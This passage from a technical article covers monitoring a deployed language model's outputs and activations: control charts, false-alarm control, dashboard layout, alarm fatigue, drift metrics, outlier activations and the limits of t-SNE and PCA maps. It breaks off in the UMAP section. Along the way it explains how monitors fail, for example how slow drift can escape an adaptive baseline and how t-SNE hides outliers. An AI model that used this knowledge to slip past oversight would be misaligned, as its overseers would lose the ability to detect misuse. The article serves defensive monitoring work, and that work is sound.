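An **EWMA chart** (exponentially weighted moving average) smooths the signal, starting from *z*₀ = μ:

*z*ₜ = λ*x*ₜ + (1 − λ)*z*ₜ₋₁, with an alarm if |*z*ₜ − μ| > *L*σ√(λ/(2 − λ))

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ gives the past more influence. The limit shown applies after the first few dozen hours.

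A **CUSUM chart** (cumulative sum) adds up deviations above the mean, after subtracting an allowance *k* each time. The sum starts at zero and cannot go below it:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − μ − *k*), with an alarm if *S*ₜ > *h*

A second sum does the same for falls. With the common settings *k* = 0.5σ and *h* = 5σ, a signal that rises by 1σ and stays there adds about 0.5σ an hour to the sum, so the sum crosses the limit after about ten hours.

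Douglas Montgomery's textbook *Introduction to Statistical Quality Control* tabulates the average number of readings before an alarm, which for hourly data is also the average number of hours.

| Lasting change in the mean | Shewhart | EWMA (λ = 0.1, *L* = 2.814) | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5σ, *h* = 5σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 500 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 31 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 | 10 |
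| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

Shewhart charts catch large jumps soonest and are the best of the three for short spikes. If a signal jumps by 4σ for a single hour, the Shewhart chart will probably raise an alarm. The EWMA moves by only 0.4σ, inside its limit of about 0.65σ, and the CUSUM gains 3.5σ, below its limit of 5σ. EWMA and CUSUM charts catch small lasting steps and slow drifts much sooner than Shewhart charts, and they perform about equally well. An operator who expects both kinds of change can run a Shewhart chart alongside either of the others.

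Suppose the model normally refuses 2% of requests. With 4,170 independent responses an hour, σ is about 0.22 percentage points, so the Shewhart limits are about 1.35% and 2.65%. A jump to 4% would trigger an alarm at once. On average, the Shewhart chart would take almost two days to detect a lasting rise to 2.22%, and the CUSUM would take about ten hours.

If people ask for different things at night, the operator needs a separate mean for each hour of the day. High hourly readings also tend to come in runs, which build up in an EWMA or CUSUM and cause extra false alarms. If the software keeps re-estimating μ from recent data, μ can move along with a slow drift, so the alarm never goes off.

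### False alarms from thousands of signals

When nothing has changed and the values follow a normal distribution, each hourly reading has a 0.27% chance of falling outside three-sigma limits. One signal therefore gives a false alarm about every 15 days, but all 16,384 features together give about 44 an hour (16,384 × 0.0027), or more than 1,000 a day. If one feature really does change, its alarm will appear among about 44 false ones.

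Even this figure is probably too low, because many features are rarely active and their hourly counts don't follow a normal distribution. A feature that is active in one response out of 100,000 has an expected count of 0.042 an hour and a standard deviation of about 0.2, so its upper limit is about 0.65 and a single active response sets off the alarm. This happens in about 4% of hours, 15 times as often as the normal distribution implies. If a quarter of the features were this rare, they alone would cause about 167 false alarms an hour. The lower limit for such a feature is also below zero, so the chart could never show that it had stopped being active.

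For such features, the operator can use limits based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, or count active responses over a day instead of an hour. An alarm that goes off at two or more active responses an hour would lower the false-alarm rate for this feature to about 0.08%.

Stricter limits reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of signals. To get only one false alarm a week from all 16,384 features, the operator would need limits of about 5.1σ. A feature that rises by 3σ has a 50% chance of crossing a 3σ limit in the first hour, but less than a 2% chance of crossing the 5.1σ limit. On average, the alarm would come after about 55 hours instead of two.

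Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's 1995 method limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It sorts the features from most to least surprising and lowers the alarm threshold when many are surprising at once. If the operator accepts 10% false alarms, a feature that changes alone must move by about 4.5σ, but if 200 features raise alarms together, 3.2σ is enough. This suits a change that affects many features, such as a new model version. It doesn't help much when only one feature changes, and in quiet times about one hour in ten would still have a false alarm.

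Another option is to chart the number of features outside their three-sigma limits. The count would normally be about 44, and if the features were independent, 65 or more would be unusual. But related features tend to be active together, so the operator should set the limit for the count from recorded hours. The engineer then has one line to watch, which can reveal a widespread change but not a change in one feature.

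### Dashboard layout

Once software selects the signals that need attention, the designer has to decide what goes on the first screen. In *What Do We Talk About When We Talk About Dashboards?* (2019), Sarikaya, Correll and colleagues sorted 83 dashboards by purpose, audience, interactive features and the meaning attached to the data, such as targets and alerts. They found that people use "dashboard" for very different things, from live operational screens to displays that support long-term strategy. An engineer on duty needs the operational kind, so a layout designed for a monthly management report would suit them poorly.

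*Dashboard Design Patterns* (Bach, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) describes common design solutions found in a collection of 144 dashboards. It presents layout as a set of trade-offs, in which showing more detail requires a larger screen, more pages or more interaction. One common layout puts the most important information at the top and the details below. The study describes what designers do and did not test which layouts people use most effectively.

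For the running example, the top row could show the count of probe scores above 0.9, the refusal rate and the number of features outside their limits, each with its control limits. Below it, a list could show the features that changed most, each with a label and a horizon graph. The heat map of all features belongs on a separate page because it is for exploration. If two model versions are running, the designer can use the grid that *Toward a Taxonomy for Adaptive Data Visualization in Analytics Applications* recommends, with categories on one axis and numerical measures on the other. Each version would have a column and each signal a row.

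Colour can help people find an alarm, depending on which part of the chart is coloured. In *Designing Dynamic Stacked Bar Charts for Alarm Semantic Levels* (2025), people responded faster and more accurately when the bars were coloured, but colouring the background had no significant effect.

A single green or red light would save the most space, but it may discourage people from looking further. *Check the box!*, a study of software for selecting job applicants, compared a highly aggregated display with one that rated several indicators on a five-point scale. In the first task, people spent 106 seconds on the opening screen with the aggregated display and 181 seconds with the other. They visited about the same number of further pages with both displays, so the evidence that aggregation makes people careless is weak.

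### Sustained attention and alarm fatigue

People are poor at watching for rare events, even over periods much shorter than an eight-hour shift in front of a wall screen. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved in regular steps around a clock face and reporting the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

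Rarity also causes misses when people are actively searching. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to find tools among other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A display that depends on an engineer noticing an event that happens once a year is therefore likely to fail, even if it encodes the event well.

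Alarms spare the operator from watching the display constantly, but too many can cause alarm fatigue, the tendency to respond late, or not at all, after many alarms that need no action. Hospitals have the best-documented cases. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from monitors in intensive care units with 77 beds in total. They checked 12,671 of the alarms that signaled an abnormal heart rhythm and found that 89% were false.

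Operators of machine-learning systems also experience alert fatigue. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning*. Several described the problem, and one admitted to ignoring most alerts.

Even the strict limits of 5.1σ leave the engineer with about 52 false alarms a year. If a serious event happens once a year and triggers an alarm, only one alarm in 53 is real. She may still check them all if each takes two minutes, so an alarm should first show the model responses that triggered it, next to a few normal ones from the same hour. The operator can also send less urgent alarms to a daily digest and wake someone only for the rest.

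### Drift in deployed models

Teams that run machine-learning models often watch for drift, a change over time in the distribution of a model's inputs, activations or outputs. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring. Software divides the values into bands and compares each band's share in the reference period, *p*ᵢ, with its current share, *q*ᵢ:

PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

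By a widely used rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no important change and a value above 0.25 means a large one.

This rule would miss the earlier example in which 40 responses jump from a probe score of 0.05 to 0.95. With ten bands, the count in the top band rises from 2 to 42 out of 4,170, but the PSI is only about 0.03. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, another common choice, uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap here is about 0.01, but it would have to be 0.03 to be significant at the 5% level with two samples of this size. Both methods respond to changes in the bulk of the data, so they can miss misuse, which may involve less than 1% of it.

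A control chart of the count above 0.9 works much better. If the count is normally two an hour, an alarm set to go off at eight or more will sound falsely about once in 38 days and catch the jump within the hour.

Larger samples cause the opposite problem. With 100,000 responses a day, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect a gap of 0.006, so it will flag harmless changes, such as more students using the model during term. Operators therefore need a threshold for how large a change must be to matter, as well as a test of whether the change is due to chance.

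Reducing the number of dimensions before testing can also help. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) compared ways of detecting artificial changes in image data. The best method overall separately tested each output of a classifier trained on the original data, with a Bonferroni correction. This result favours monitoring a few trained probes over thousands of raw activations, although a probe can miss changes unrelated to the property it was trained to read.

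A drift alarm shows that a distribution has changed, but the model and the probe may be working as well as before. A probe can also get worse without triggering the alarm, for example if it stops detecting misuse in longer prompts and its scores stay low. Someone has to check a sample of responses by hand to find out whether the model or the probe has become worse. If 0.05% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 100 a day will contain a harmful one about every 20 days, so the operator should add responses that are more likely to be harmful, such as those flagged by a second classifier.

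## Why activation vectors do not fit the standard mappings

The 4,096 numbers in an activation vector usually don't measure anything an engineer can name. The lists of tasks and encodings depend on named quantities, such as a refusal rate, a probe score or an hourly count of responses.

Coordinate 1,415 of an activation vector is formally an attribute, since every response has a value for it. But someone asking one of the example questions that Amar and colleagues give for their tasks, such as "Order the cars by weight", already knows what the attribute is. Software can order the day's responses by coordinate 1,415, but nobody could say what the order means. Hohman and colleagues relay the point that people can make sense of images and text, but not of abstract vector spaces.

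### Coordinates without names

A vector's coordinates depend on the basis, which is the set of axes used to measure it. Rotating the grid on a map changes the towns' coordinates but not the distances between them.

In most language models, each layer reads from a shared vector called the residual stream and adds its output to that vector. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that layers read from and write to the stream only through weight matrices. Rotating the stream's axes and adjusting the matrices to match would therefore change every coordinate but not the text the model produces.

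Rotating the vector (3, 1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 2.83), so a chart of the first coordinate would show a drop of more than half although nothing in the model had changed. A probe's score stays the same if its weights are rotated too. Weights of (2, 0) give the original vector a score of 6, and the rotated weights, (1.41, 1.41), give the rotated vector the same score.

A basis is arbitrary, or non-privileged, if nothing in the model makes its axes special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with a privileged basis, in which part of the architecture, such as an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, treats each coordinate separately. Researchers call the coordinates of a privileged basis neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that they all will.

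In theory, the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, but in practice they are somewhat special. In a model with 1,280 coordinates, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes reached extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, large values would spread over many coordinates. The researchers then trained a model with a different random rotation at every point where a layer reads or writes, and it performed as well as the original. The special axes therefore seem to be a side effect of training. The researchers suspect that the cause is the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, but they did not prove it. A coordinate that stands out on a chart does not necessarily represent a concept.

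### More concepts than coordinates

In superposition, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. No rotation can therefore give each concept its own coordinate, because that would require every direction to be at right angles to the others.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied very small networks that had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were active most of the time, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was rarely active, networks stored more than two by using overlapping directions. Overlapping directions interfere with each other, but rare concepts are seldom active together, and an activation function can filter out small amounts of interference.

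Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart, with the first along the horizontal axis. At full strength, the five concepts give horizontal coordinates of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A reading of 0.31 could come from the second concept, from the fifth, or from the first at about a third of its strength. Rotating the axes only changes which concepts an engineer might confuse.

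The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Later work on language models often starts from superposition. For example, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes each neuron as contributing to several features depending on context. The sparse autoencoder in the running example has four features for every coordinate, but its designer chose that ratio, so the number of features isn't a count of the model's concepts.

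### Too many pairs to look at

The Correlate task starts with two attributes that the user has already picked. The cars in the data sets used by Amar and colleagues had 10 attributes, which make 45 pairs, so a student could look at them all. An activation vector with 4,096 coordinates has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 pairs. An engineer who spent one second on each scatterplot, eight hours a day, would need 291 days to see them all.

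Software can compute all the correlations quickly, but they depend on the choice of axes. For any set of vectors, there is a rotation after which all 8,386,560 correlations are zero. We therefore learn little about the model from a correlation of 0.6 between two coordinates unless those two axes are meaningful.

Three kinds of chart are meant for data with many attributes. The limits below apply to a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels.

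| Chart | Layout | Assumed size | Coordinates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatterplot matrix | A grid with a small scatterplot for every pair | 100 pixels per plot | About 10 |
| Parallel coordinates | A vertical axis for each coordinate and a line across all axes for each response | 40 pixels between axes | About 50 |
| Heat map | A column for each coordinate and a row for each response | 2 pixels per cell | 960, for 540 responses |

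A scatterplot matrix of all 4,096 coordinates, with panels of that size, would be about 113 metres wide and equally tall at the pixel density of a 24-inch screen. In a parallel coordinates plot, people read a relationship from the lines between two neighbouring axes, so any one order of the axes shows only 4,095 pairs. An engineer would need at least 2,048 orders to see every pair. One hour's responses would also put 4,170 overlapping lines on the screen.

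These limits come from screen arithmetic and rough guesses at a usable size, because there is little experimental evidence. Johansson and Forsell's *Evaluation of Parallel Coordinates* found surprisingly few user studies given the amount of research on the technique. *Perceiving patterns in parallel coordinates*, by Johansson, Forsell and colleagues, did test how much noise people tolerate before they stop recognising patterns. Blumenschein's *Pattern Driven Design of Visualizations for High Dimensional Data* (2020) notes a lack of empirical studies for choosing among such charts by task. The nearest evidence comes from pilot tests by Saket and colleagues, in which people struggled with simple charts of more than 50 marks, so charts probably become unreadable well before they fill the screen.

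A heat map can show a whole vector if the software wraps it into a 64 by 64 grid. But neighbouring cells are unrelated, so neither a dark patch nor the average colour of a region means anything, though the average is what people read best from colour. The grid is still good for noticing that a few values are far larger than the rest.

### Choosing a distance

Finding clusters or unusual responses requires deciding which responses are similar. Amar and colleagues left "What other cereals are most similar to Trix?" off their list because the answer is too subjective. A cereal analyst can answer it by choosing which attributes count, such as sugar and fibre. Nobody can choose this way among the coordinates of an activation vector, because they are unnamed. Software therefore normally uses all of them, and which responses count as similar depends on the distance formula.

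Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, and cosine similarity compares only their directions:

distance(*u*, *v*) = √Σ(*u*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)²

cosine(*u*, *v*) = Σ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Here ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine.

Suppose three responses have three coordinates each: A = (1, 2, 1000), B = (1, 2, 1100) and C = (−1, −2, 1005). A and B match in the first two coordinates, which are of ordinary size, while C has the opposite sign in both.

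| Pair | Distance | Cosine | Distance without the large coordinate | Cosine without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 0.99999998 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 6.7 | 0.99999 | 4.5 | −1 |

C is the closest match to A by Euclidean distance, because the large coordinate dominates the others. B still has the highest cosine similarity to A, but the scores differ only from the fifth decimal place, so any chart would show all three responses as identical.

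A common remedy is to standardise the data by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In this example, that puts A at a distance of 2.2 from B and 3.0 from C, so B becomes the closest match. L1 distance, which sums absolute differences, reduces the influence of large gaps because it doesn't square them, but here it would still give 100 for B and 11 for C, so C would still be closer.

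### Outlier coordinates in language models

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied four older language models with 768 coordinates per layer and found that one to five "rogue dimensions" often dominated both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between random words. When they removed the three coordinates with the highest variance from layer 9 of GPT-2 and recomputed the Euclidean distances, the new distances explained only 0.2% of the variation in the old ones.

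The same coordinates often had little influence on the models' predictions and responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Standardising the vectors made their similarity match human judgements of word meaning better in almost every layer. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where these coordinates also varied a lot. Standardising treats the model's axes as special, but it works here because the outliers lie along those axes.

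Larger models have even more extreme values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports values of 2,622 and 1,547 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median size was 0.2. They occurred in two fixed coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Setting four such values to zero reduced the model's average accuracy from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their usual averages barely changed it. The model evidently needs these values, but they carry almost no information about a particular text.

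A heat map with 256 shades from 0 to 2,622 would give every value below about 10 the same shade. The hundredth-largest value in that example was 10.6, so all but about a hundred of some 40,000 cells would look identical.

Averaging over tokens can turn these constants into a false signal. Suppose the average includes one token with a value of 2,557 in one coordinate. That coordinate will average about 26 for a 100-token response and 2.6 for a 1,000-token response. Even if the two responses differed by 0.2 in every other coordinate, those differences alone would give a distance of only 12.8, compared with 23 from this coordinate. Clustering would then mostly group responses by length. The operator can avoid this by leaving such tokens out of the average.

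Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found massive activations in 20 of 24 recent open models or training checkpoints. Peaks ranged from the low hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to about 700,000 in a Gemma 3 model. They also rose during the training of one family. A colour scale that suits one model version may therefore fail on the next. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than comparable models without this design.

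The choice of layer also matters. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how one or two early blocks of a model add the extreme values and a few late blocks cancel them, so the values mainly affect the layers in between. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the extreme values to the weights of one layer.

Researchers disagree about whether model designers could eliminate outlier activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them by changing how the model normalises its activations, without making it worse at predicting text. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), small models with a separate, protected channel for their answers still developed outliers inside that channel. Anyone monitoring a finished model still has to handle the outliers in the display.

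*Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, September 2026) supports giving these coordinates less weight. It reports that several parts of later layers respond less to massive coordinates than to nearly all others, while still adding to them. "Read-blindness", the paper's term for this, is rather strong, because by the paper's formula the matrix that extracts the content passed on by attention still gives a typical massive coordinate about 28% to 43% of the average squared weight in the layer where it responds least. But raw Euclidean distance puts the most weight on coordinates that much of the model responds to less strongly.

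Distances other than cosine may help. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that L1 distance and rank-based measures beat cosine for models whose vectors fall within a narrow range of directions. Operators still need to test a distance on their own data, for example by checking whether the ten nearest neighbours of a known attack are also attacks.

### When all distances look alike

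High dimensions cause another problem, even without outliers. Suppose each of *d* coordinates varies independently with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, following a normal distribution. For two random vectors, each squared difference averages 2 and has a standard deviation of √8. The sum of *d* such terms averages 2*d* and has a standard deviation of √(8*d*). Taking the square root halves the relative spread, so distances vary around their average by about

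1/√(2*d*)

The spread of distances between vectors falls from about 50% with 2 coordinates to 1.1% with 4,096, so nearly all pairs of 4,096-coordinate vectors are between 87 and 94 units apart. Among 3 million older responses, the one nearest to a new response would be only about 5% closer than average. This effect, called concentration of distances, would undermine attempts to find new kinds of response by sorting today's vectors by distance to their nearest older neighbour, since all of them would get almost the same score.

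The calculation assumes unstructured data, though, and real activations may lie near far fewer than 4,096 dimensions. For normally distributed data, the number that matters is the effective dimension:

*d*ₑ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along axis i after a rotation that removes all correlations. If ten axes have a variance of 100 and the other 4,086 have 0.1, the effective dimension is about 20, and distances spread by 16%, which is enough to distinguish near points from far ones again.

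Groups can also be distinct when all 4,096 dimensions are taken together. If two groups differ by half a standard deviation in every coordinate, their histograms overlap heavily on any single coordinate. But the average distance between two points is 96 if they come from different groups and 90.5 if they come from the same group, a gap of more than five standard deviations of those distances.

An operator can check which situation applies by measuring the distances between a few thousand random pairs of recorded vectors. If the distances vary by only about 1%, nearest neighbours are not very informative. A wide spread is more promising but doesn't prove that the distance is useful. A single rogue coordinate also produces a wide spread, so the operator should repeat the measurement after standardising the coordinates.

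### Two repairs

Projection methods such as PCA, t-SNE and UMAP can reduce each activation vector to two coordinates, which places it as a point on a scatterplot where people can look for groups by position. Like the original dimensions, the two new axes usually have no names, and the layout depends on how the software measured similarity.

Alternatively, software can re-express each vector as sparse autoencoder features with text labels. The engineer then has named attributes again, and can ask which responses scored highest on "avoiding suspicion". But 16,384 features make 134,209,536 pairs to compare, sixteen times as many as the original coordinates make. If the labels describe the features correctly, the engineer can use them to pick a few pairs worth looking at.

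## How two-dimensional projections work and what they lose

The three most common projection methods are principal component analysis (PCA), t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) and uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP). Each takes vectors *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, one per response, and maps them to two-dimensional points *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The methods preserve different properties of the data, and no method can preserve them all.

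### Why some loss is unavoidable

In a plane, at most three points can be equally far from one another, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. A fourth would have to be above the triangle, in a third dimension. Each extra dimension allows one more point, so 4,096 dimensions allow 4,097, almost as many as the 4,170 responses an hour in the running example.

If 4,097 responses were all equally different from one another, any flat map of them would still place the farthest pair of points at least 66 times as far apart as the nearest pair. This is because that many points cannot keep a minimum distance from each other without spreading over a wide area. The map would show some responses as similar and others as very different, and all of this variation would come from the projection.

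Real activations are not exactly equidistant, but points with independent coordinates come close, with nearly all distances between 87 and 94 in the earlier calculation. Projection also distorts neighbourhoods, because a point in a plane can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others, while a central point in thousands of dimensions can be the nearest neighbour of nearly all of them. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) cites a proof that any method with a fixed number of output dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all inputs. Those inputs include a great deal of structureless data, though, and activations that lie near a low-dimensional surface should lose less.

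### PCA

PCA shows the data from the angle at which the points spread out most. Software first subtracts the average vector from every *x*. It then finds the direction *w*₁ that solves

maximise Var(*w* · *x*), where ‖*w*‖ = 1

and a second direction *w*₂, at right angles to the first, with the largest remaining variance. The map coordinates of a response are *w*₁ · *x* and *w*₂ · *x*. Each is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, like the score of a linear probe, except that PCA picks the weights to maximise variance and uses no labels.

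PCA can shorten distances but never lengthen them. Two responses that are 30 units apart on the map are at least 30 units apart in the data, but two at the same point on the map may differ greatly in the dimensions that PCA dropped. In the earlier example with ten axes of variance 100 and 4,086 of variance 0.1, the two map axes would account for only 14% of the total variance. Groups that differ only along one of the other eight large axes would overlap completely.

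The operator can also save the two directions and use them to place later responses on the same map, which the original t-SNE cannot do. However, a coordinate with extreme values can dominate an axis, so the choice of distance matters here as well.

### t-SNE

t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods instead of directions. It turns the distances between vectors into similarities, does the same for the points on the map, and moves the points until the two sets of similarities match as well as it can make them.

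The similarity of response *j* to response *i* is

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the two vectors and the sum runs over every response *k* other than *i*. The similarities from one response to all the others therefore add up to 1. The width σᵢ controls how quickly they fall with distance.

The user sets σᵢ indirectly, by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each response should have. Perplexity equals 2 to the power *H*, where *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* is the entropy of the response's similarities. If a response is equally similar to 30 others and not at all to the rest, its perplexity is exactly 30. For each response, software searches for the σᵢ that gives the chosen perplexity, so σᵢ is small where responses are crowded and large where they are sparse. This adjustment removes most of the information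 about density, so a tight group and a loose one can come out the same size. In *t-viSNE*, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020) set out to address this and several other known pitfalls.

Software then combines the two directions into one value for each pair:

*p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*

On the map, similarity follows a different curve:

*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖*y*ₖ − *y*ₗ‖²)⁻¹

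with the sum over all pairs of different points. This curve falls slowly. At a map distance of 3 the numerator is 0.1, where a normal curve with a width of 1 would give 0.011. The slow fall allows moderately dissimilar responses to sit well apart, which relieves the crowding that results from having so little room in a plane.

The quantity that t-SNE minimises is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities:

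KL = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ)

Points usually start at random positions close together. At each step, pairs with *p* above *q* move closer and pairs with *p* below *q* move apart. For about the first 250 steps, standard software multiplies every *p* by a constant such as 12. This "early exaggeration" pulls points into tight clumps that can still move past one another.

The divergence penalizes separating similar responses much more than placing dissimilar ones together. Suppose two near neighbours have *p* = 0.01, but the map separates them, so *q* = 0.001. The pair adds 0.023 to the total. If the map instead puts two dissimilar responses together, so that *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.01, the pair contributes −0.0023. This second mistake is penalized only because all the *q* values must add up to 1, so a larger *q* for one pair leaves less for the others. t-SNE therefore preserves local structure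 much better than the distances between far-apart groups.

t-SNE can also get stuck in a poor layout. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) ran it with default settings on points along a straight line, and the line came out tangled because some sections had interlocked early on.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

The formula for *p*(*j*|*i*) has a surprising consequence. Suppose every squared distance grows by the same constant *C*. Each exponential then becomes

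exp(−(*d*² + *C*) / 2σ²) = exp(−*d*² / 2σ²) · exp(−*C* / 2σ²)

The last factor is the same for all of a response's neighbours, so it cancels from the numerator and every term of the denominator. The similarities at any given σ are therefore unchanged, and the search for the σ that gives the chosen perplexity ends at the same value. t-SNE has the same input in both cases and produces the same map.

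The table compares two data sets, each with two groups of responses. The silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are. For each response, the score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the average distance to the other responses in its group and *b* is the average distance to the responses in the other group. A score near 1 means clear separation, and 0 means almost none.

| | First data set | Second data set |
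|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a group | 1 | 1,001 |
| Squared distance between groups | 9 | 1,009 |
| Distance within a group | 1 | 31.64 |
| Distance between groups | 3 | 31.76 |
| How much farther the other group is | 200% | 0.4% |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.004 |
| Similarity within, relative to between (σ = 1) | 55 | 55 |

An engineer who sees two distinct islands on the map cannot tell which of these data sets she has.

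High-dimensional noise produces the second kind of data because independent noise in thousands of coordinates adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. In the earlier example of two groups that differ by half a standard deviation in every coordinate, squared distances average 8,192 within groups and 9,216 between them. Subtracting 8,191 from both leaves 1 and 1,025. If every squared distance equaled its average, t-SNE would draw the same map as it would if points were 32 times as far from the other group's members as from their own. The real distances differ by only 6%.

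The map would correctly show two groups, although their silhouette score is only about 0.06. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring a constant may help filter out noise. PCA would also separate these groups, by dropping most of the noisy dimensions. Its axes keep the original units, unlike those of a t-SNE map, so an engineer could read off a gap of 32 and compare it with a typical distance of 90.

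### What the proofs establish about clusters

The main theorem of Bergam and colleagues generalizes the derivation to any data set of *n* points split into groups of at least two. For any factor between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" data set whose silhouette score is the original score times that factor, and t-SNE has exactly the same possible final maps for both data sets at every perplexity. Even a perfect-looking map, with each of two equal groups shrunk to a single spot, could come from data with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero.

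An exact impostor for *n* points may need *n* − 1 dimensions. The activations from a day's 100,000 responses have only 4,096, so the theorem does not guarantee an exact impostor for them. Many analysts also run PCA before t-SNE to reduce dimensions, and then the added constant no longer cancels exactly. But in the researchers' tests with 1,000 points, data sets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps after this step. They also built an impostor for a real set of 2,638 cells with 50 measurements each, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the original's. The impostor kept every cell's neighbours in the same order and changed only how much nearer they were than other cells.

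A second theorem, on stability, shows that any two maps t-SNE can produce from *n* points can come from two data sets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. The points in both data sets are nearly equidistant. Bergam and colleagues started from 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by 1% or less, and obtained completely different maps.

Adding a single point can hide real clusters in a t-SNE map. Researchers drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups. They then added a point at the overall average. Random points in so many dimensions are about 1.4 times as far from one another as from the centre, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and took a large share of their similarity. The two groups disappeared from the t-SNE map but remained clear under PCA. A similar test used 1,024-dimensional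 language-model vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 such points reduced the silhouette score of the topics on the map by as much as half. The added points were artificial, but responses close to the overall average could plausibly occur in real traffic.

t-SNE also hides outliers. Every response's similarities add up to 1 however far away it is, so even the strangest response has neighbours that pull it in. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the gap between it and the rest of the points, divided by the width of the rest. They prove that for large data sets this ratio can never exceed about 3.3 on a t-SNE map, whatever it is in the data. In practice it rarely exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records that included 50 frauds, PCA kept most of the frauds apart and t-SNE mixed them in with everyone else.

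These results seem to contradict an older proof by Linderman and Steinerberger that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters. Their theorem covers the early exaggeration phase and makes three assumptions:

1. Any two points in the same cluster have *p*ᵢⱼ of at least 1 / (10*n* × cluster size).
2. The exaggeration factor and the step size suit the data. The standard settings do, up to about 20,000 points.
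3. All points start inside a tiny square.

Each cluster on the map then shrinks exponentially fast towards a small ball. The ball is smaller when the cluster's points have less similarity to other clusters, and if they have a lot, the theorem guarantees nothing useful. Two clusters could land on the same spot, but this is extremely unlikely from a random start.

Both proofs can hold because Linderman and Steinerberger start with clustered data and show that the map is clustered, while Bergam and colleagues start with a clustered map and show that it implies little about distances in the data. They also mean different things by "clustered". Linderman and Steinerberger define it by the similarities *p*ᵢⱼ, which an added constant leaves unchanged, so by their definition both data sets in the table above are equally clustered. By silhouette score, one is strongly clustered and the other hardly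 at all.

The older result also does not cover data that fall short of its assumptions. Yang and colleagues, whom Bergam and colleagues cite, found real data sets with known clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. For a day's 100,000 responses, the standard settings fall outside the range of the second assumption, which slows the shrinking but does not necessarily prevent it.

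### What UMAP really minimises

UMAP begins by finding each response's *k* nearest neighbours, 15 by default. It gives neighbour *j* of response *i* the similarity

μ(*i*→*j*) = exp(−(*d*ᵢⱼ − *d*ᵢ₁) / σᵢ)

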